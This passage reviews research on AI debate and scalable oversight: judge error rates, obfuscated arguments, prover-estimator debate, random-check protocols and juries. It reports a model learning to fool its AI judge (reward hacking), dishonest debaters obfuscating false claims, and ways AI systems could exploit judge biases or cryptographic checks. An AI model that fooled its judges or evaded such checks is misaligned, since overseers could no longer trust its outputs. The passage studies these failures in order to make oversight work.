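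*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a real example of training that exploits a judge, though the judge was an AI model. When the researchers trained a model directly on the judge's rewards for mathematics problems, the rewards kept rising, but the model was learning to fool the judge, which is often easier than solving the problem.

Measuring ε against the questions people normally meet also gives Bob too much power. A comment on Irving's proposal explained why, using an oracle that reports whether any given computer program will eventually stop. If μ covers all programs equally, those relevant to a particular debate are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Alice then wins only if she can prove her claim without the oracle. Similarly, if questions about survey methods make up 0.1% of the questions people normally meet, and ε is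 1%, Bob could overwrite every answer a human judge gives about survey methods.

Developers could instead record the questions that trained debaters ask and measure ε on those. Bob's allowance would then be a more sensible size. But the judge might be wrong far more often on these questions, and the questions would change as training continued.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objected that experiments can't measure ε without correct answers to compare with the judge's. Irving first suggested using larger and more expert teams, which requires knowing μ. He also suggested that developers could raise ε until the AI system can no longer make progress on useful work, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. He wasn't enthusiastic about this option. Its weakness is that it finds the highest error rate the work can tolerate, which may be lower than the judge's real one. If progress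 stops at 2% and the judge is wrong on 5% of questions, the protocol guarantees nothing.

Experiments with human judges haven't measured ε on the questions that matter most. Carro and colleagues note that because they assigned their debaters fixed statements to defend, their results describe judges' average accuracy, not their accuracy on the worst claims a debater could reach.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

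Debate can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes, because Bob may be unable to find the flaw in Alice's argument.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one that is wrong. The judge checks only that step. For a computation with a million simple logical steps, she reads about 23 bits: 20 to see which step Bob chose and three to check it. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited abilities, so Bob can always find an error if there is one. The verdict also depends on a single check, so one mistake by the judge can reverse it.

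Real debaters have limited abilities, and a dishonest one can exploit this by splitting an easy question into sub-claims so hard that nobody can tell which is false. Beth Barnes described this tactic in 2020, while working on debate with Paul Christiano. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calls it the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers.

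Suppose x is the product of two 300-digit primes, and Alice falsely claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob picks a range, she divides it into ten more, and they continue until they reach a single number, which the judge can test by division. Both debaters can use a standard test to find out quickly that x isn't prime, so Bob knows that some of Alice's claims are false. But he would have to factor x to follow the false claims down to a factor, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. If he guesses, he will almost certainly end at a number that doesn't divide x, and Alice will win.

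A research report could cause the same difficulty. Bob might know from other evidence that its conclusion is wrong without knowing which of its 300 claims is false. If only one is false and he picks one at random, he will miss it 299 times out of 300. Obfuscated arguments appeared unplanned in early debate experiments, so training may well produce them.

An earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, avoids the problem by having Alice write out her full argument in enough detail for a human to judge any part of it. For a large piece of software, she would have to document how and why every part works. This gives up much of the benefit of debate, which is that the debaters have to examine only the parts they disagree about.

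### Estimating where the flaw might be

Prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, gives Bob an easier job. He doesn't have to find the flaw, only to give reasonable probabilities for where it might be. The debate works as follows:

1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's main claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob estimates the probability of every combination of true and false sub-claims.
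4. Alice picks a sub-claim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. They repeat the last three steps with that sub-claim, until they reach a question that the human judge can answer.

Alice earns a reward when Bob's new estimates or the judge's final answer conflicts with Bob's previous estimate in the direction she predicted. The possible reward grows each round, so an honest Alice who finally exposes Bob gains more than she lost earlier.

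In the prime number example, Bob gives Alice's main claim a probability of zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly one of her ten ranges contains a factor and that neither debater knows which. Bob can say that each range is 90% likely to be free of factors, but that there is no chance all ten are. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one of her claims to be false. If Alice picks a range that has no factors, Bob's estimate is only ten percentage points too low. If she does so again in the next round, he is off by about one point. She can't point to a large mistake, so she earns almost nothing.

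Bob can also treat a true argument this way. Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten steps, all correct. Bob can again give each step a probability of 90% and the conclusion zero. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only ten percentage points off on each step, so Alice still can't expose a large error. The protocol rejects the true argument along with the false one because it can't distinguish between them.

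An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if changing each sub-answer with probability at most δ changes the conclusion with probability at most ρδ. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has ρ = 10, so 10% doubt about each step can create 100% doubt about the conclusion. If a claim depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, so 10% doubt about each study creates at most 40% doubt about the conclusion, however Bob arranges the doubts.

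Mathematical proofs usually fail this test because they depend on every step being correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, where a computer can check them, and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. This seems a sensible division, but a research report can also contain a chain of empirical steps that all have to be right, and Lean can't check those.

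Their main theorem is that Bob can match a dishonest Alice without much more computing power than she has. However, the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each round. That factor is 64 for two sub-claims, over a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for an argument based on 99 papers.

The proof also shows only that a good enough Bob exists, not that training will find him. It constructs him by a procedure that nobody could run in practice, because every step needs the correct answers. The main theorem in the 2025 version was wrong because the definition of stability contained a mistake, which three later co-authors found and corrected.

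### One random check among 66 papers

Li and colleagues designed a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. In their example, a statistical assumption needs support from most of 99 published papers. Suppose Alice says that 66 support it.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at most 49 papers really support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because a claim he picks at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance of being false, or slightly more than a quarter. The chance that ten independent checks find no false claim is at most about 5%.

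Now suppose Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption. A single false claim would make her conclusion wrong, so Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. Under the rules, he can instead show that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, and she immediately loses.

The general version of this idea uses a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. A set of sub-claims is decisive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim a weight so that the weights in every decisive set add up to at least 1, while keeping the total weight of all the sub-claims as small as possible. That smallest total is ρ. He then picks a sub-claim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false answers form a decisive set, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

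When Alice claims 66 papers, every decisive set contains at least 17 of them. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, which makes ρ 66/17, or about 3.9. ρ is the same quantity as the stability number in prover-estimator debate, where the value of 4 came from an argument supported by exactly two thirds of a large number of studies.

The judge may be unable to tell whether a paper is correct, so Alice has to defend it with further sub-claims. If the argument goes d levels deep, Bob's chance of following her false answers all the way to the judge is at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching her reliably takes on the order of ρᵈ debates. The table shows how quickly this number grows for three levels of the same form.

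| Alice's argument at each level | ρ | Chance that one debate catches a false claim (at least) | Debates needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A majority of 99 is enough, and she claims 66 | 3.9 | 1 in 59 | about 174 |
| A majority of 99 is enough, and she claims 60 | 5.5 | 1 in 162 | about 485 |
| A majority of 99 is enough, and she claims 50 | 50 | 1 in 125,000 | about 374,000 |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 1 in 970,299 | about 2.9 million |

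Each debate ends with one human judgment. In the first row, 174 judgments take the place of checking 970,299 separate questions. In the last row, random checking is no better than checking every question.

Obfuscation doesn't help Alice here, because Bob needs to understand only how her argument fits together. He can also use the same strategy whatever she does, and his chance of catching her is guaranteed for every individual question. By contrast, in prover-estimator debate his best strategy can depend on hers in complicated ways, and the guarantee holds only on average. But this protocol still requires an honest Alice to know the answers to all her sub-claims, and her claim needs a decomposition with a low ρ at every level.

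Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. To be right at least 95% of the time, Bob and the judge together must ask the human oracle at least 0.9 × ρᵈ questions, which is about 53 in the first row. This holds even if Bob is honest and can see Alice's whole argument in advance, provided the final questions are all different. With fewer questions, there is always some decisive set of answers that they will probably never look at.

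A better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how human judgment works. In mathematics, theorists get much stronger results by examining a program's instructions, but Li and colleagues think this is unlikely to work for people, who have no code to read.

### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Debate needs two AI systems of similar ability, one of them truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this, so they use stability to remove the second debater. Their main protocols cover ε-robust computations, which can tolerate a fraction ε of wrong answers.

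In the most efficient of these protocols, the AI system lists all the questions in the computation and the human answers to them. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, and proves that the computation gives the claimed output when it runs on those answers. The checker then chooses about 1/ε random positions on the list. The system reveals the questions and answers at those positions, and a person answers the same questions to check whether the answers match. The system can't change an answer now, because the list would no longer match the fingerprint.

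With 10,000 human judgments and an error tolerance (ε) of 1%, up to 100 false answers do no harm. If more than 100 are false, each random check has more than a 1% chance of finding one, and 300 checks will find at least one about 95% of the time. A person therefore answers 300 questions instead of 10,000.

Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no protocol of this kind can work for every computation. The intuition they give is that if a single wrong answer could change the output, the checker would have to check every answer.

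An AI system that could break the protocol's cryptography could cheat. Chen and colleagues also have a version without cryptography, but it needs more human checks when later questions depend on earlier answers. Developers also have to specify the whole computation in advance. For a research report, someone would have to write down exactly how to choose the 10,000 questions and combine the answers, whereas in a debate Alice can divide up her argument as she goes.

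### Whose errors the proofs cover

In their proofs, Li, Chen, Brown-Cohen and their colleagues all adopt the constitutive reading, in which the human oracle's answers are correct by definition. Their protocols can therefore catch an AI system that misreports human judgment, but not a mistake in that judgment. Irving's ε-assumption is the exception, because it makes sense only if the human can be wrong by some standard other than their own answers.

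Suppose a debate in Li and colleagues' protocol ends on a question about a certain kind of correlation, which the judge always mistakes for a causal effect. Alice loses if she gives the true answer, because it won't match the judge's, and wins if she gives the answer the judge will give. In the proof that honesty is Alice's best strategy, the judge's answer counts as the honest one, so training would reward her for learning the judge's mistake.

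Random errors cause a different problem, because the proof assumes an oracle that always gives the same answer. If developers ran 174 debates and rejected Alice's claim if she lost any of them, they would reject a true claim about 83% of the time with a judge who erred on 1% of questions. Having three judges vote on each final question would reduce this to about 5%, if their errors were independent.

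A stable argument protects against some of the judge's own errors, but less so in deeper debates. If each of a debate's d levels is like a claim supported by 66 out of 99 papers, as few as 17ᵈ wrong answers out of 99ᵈ can reverse the conclusion. This is 17% of the final questions with one level, 3% with two and 0.5% with three.

The same figures show how Irving's rule would limit deep arguments. Suppose μ weights the final questions of a three-level argument equally and ε is 1%. Bob could then overwrite about 9,700 answers, and he needs only 4,913 to reverse a conclusion with two-thirds support at every level. Developers who want deep debates therefore have to assume a very accurate judge.

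Another approach is to replace the single judge with a jury. In 2026, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata wrote about "judge hacking", in which debaters learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues, the three argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims debaters can reach, and they predict that larger juries won't help if the jurors share a bias. They also ask how juries should use jurors' confidence, how diverse juries should be, whether jurors should talk to one another and whether to combine people with AI models.

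Carro and colleagues offer some early evidence on these questions. In panels of seven AI judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges had different underlying models and personas. When they were all copies of one model, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. The experiment changed the models and personas together, so it can't show which helped. Increasing panels from three judges to seven made no reliable difference. People who discussed a debate with two AI models didn't improve significantly more than those who discussed it with other people.
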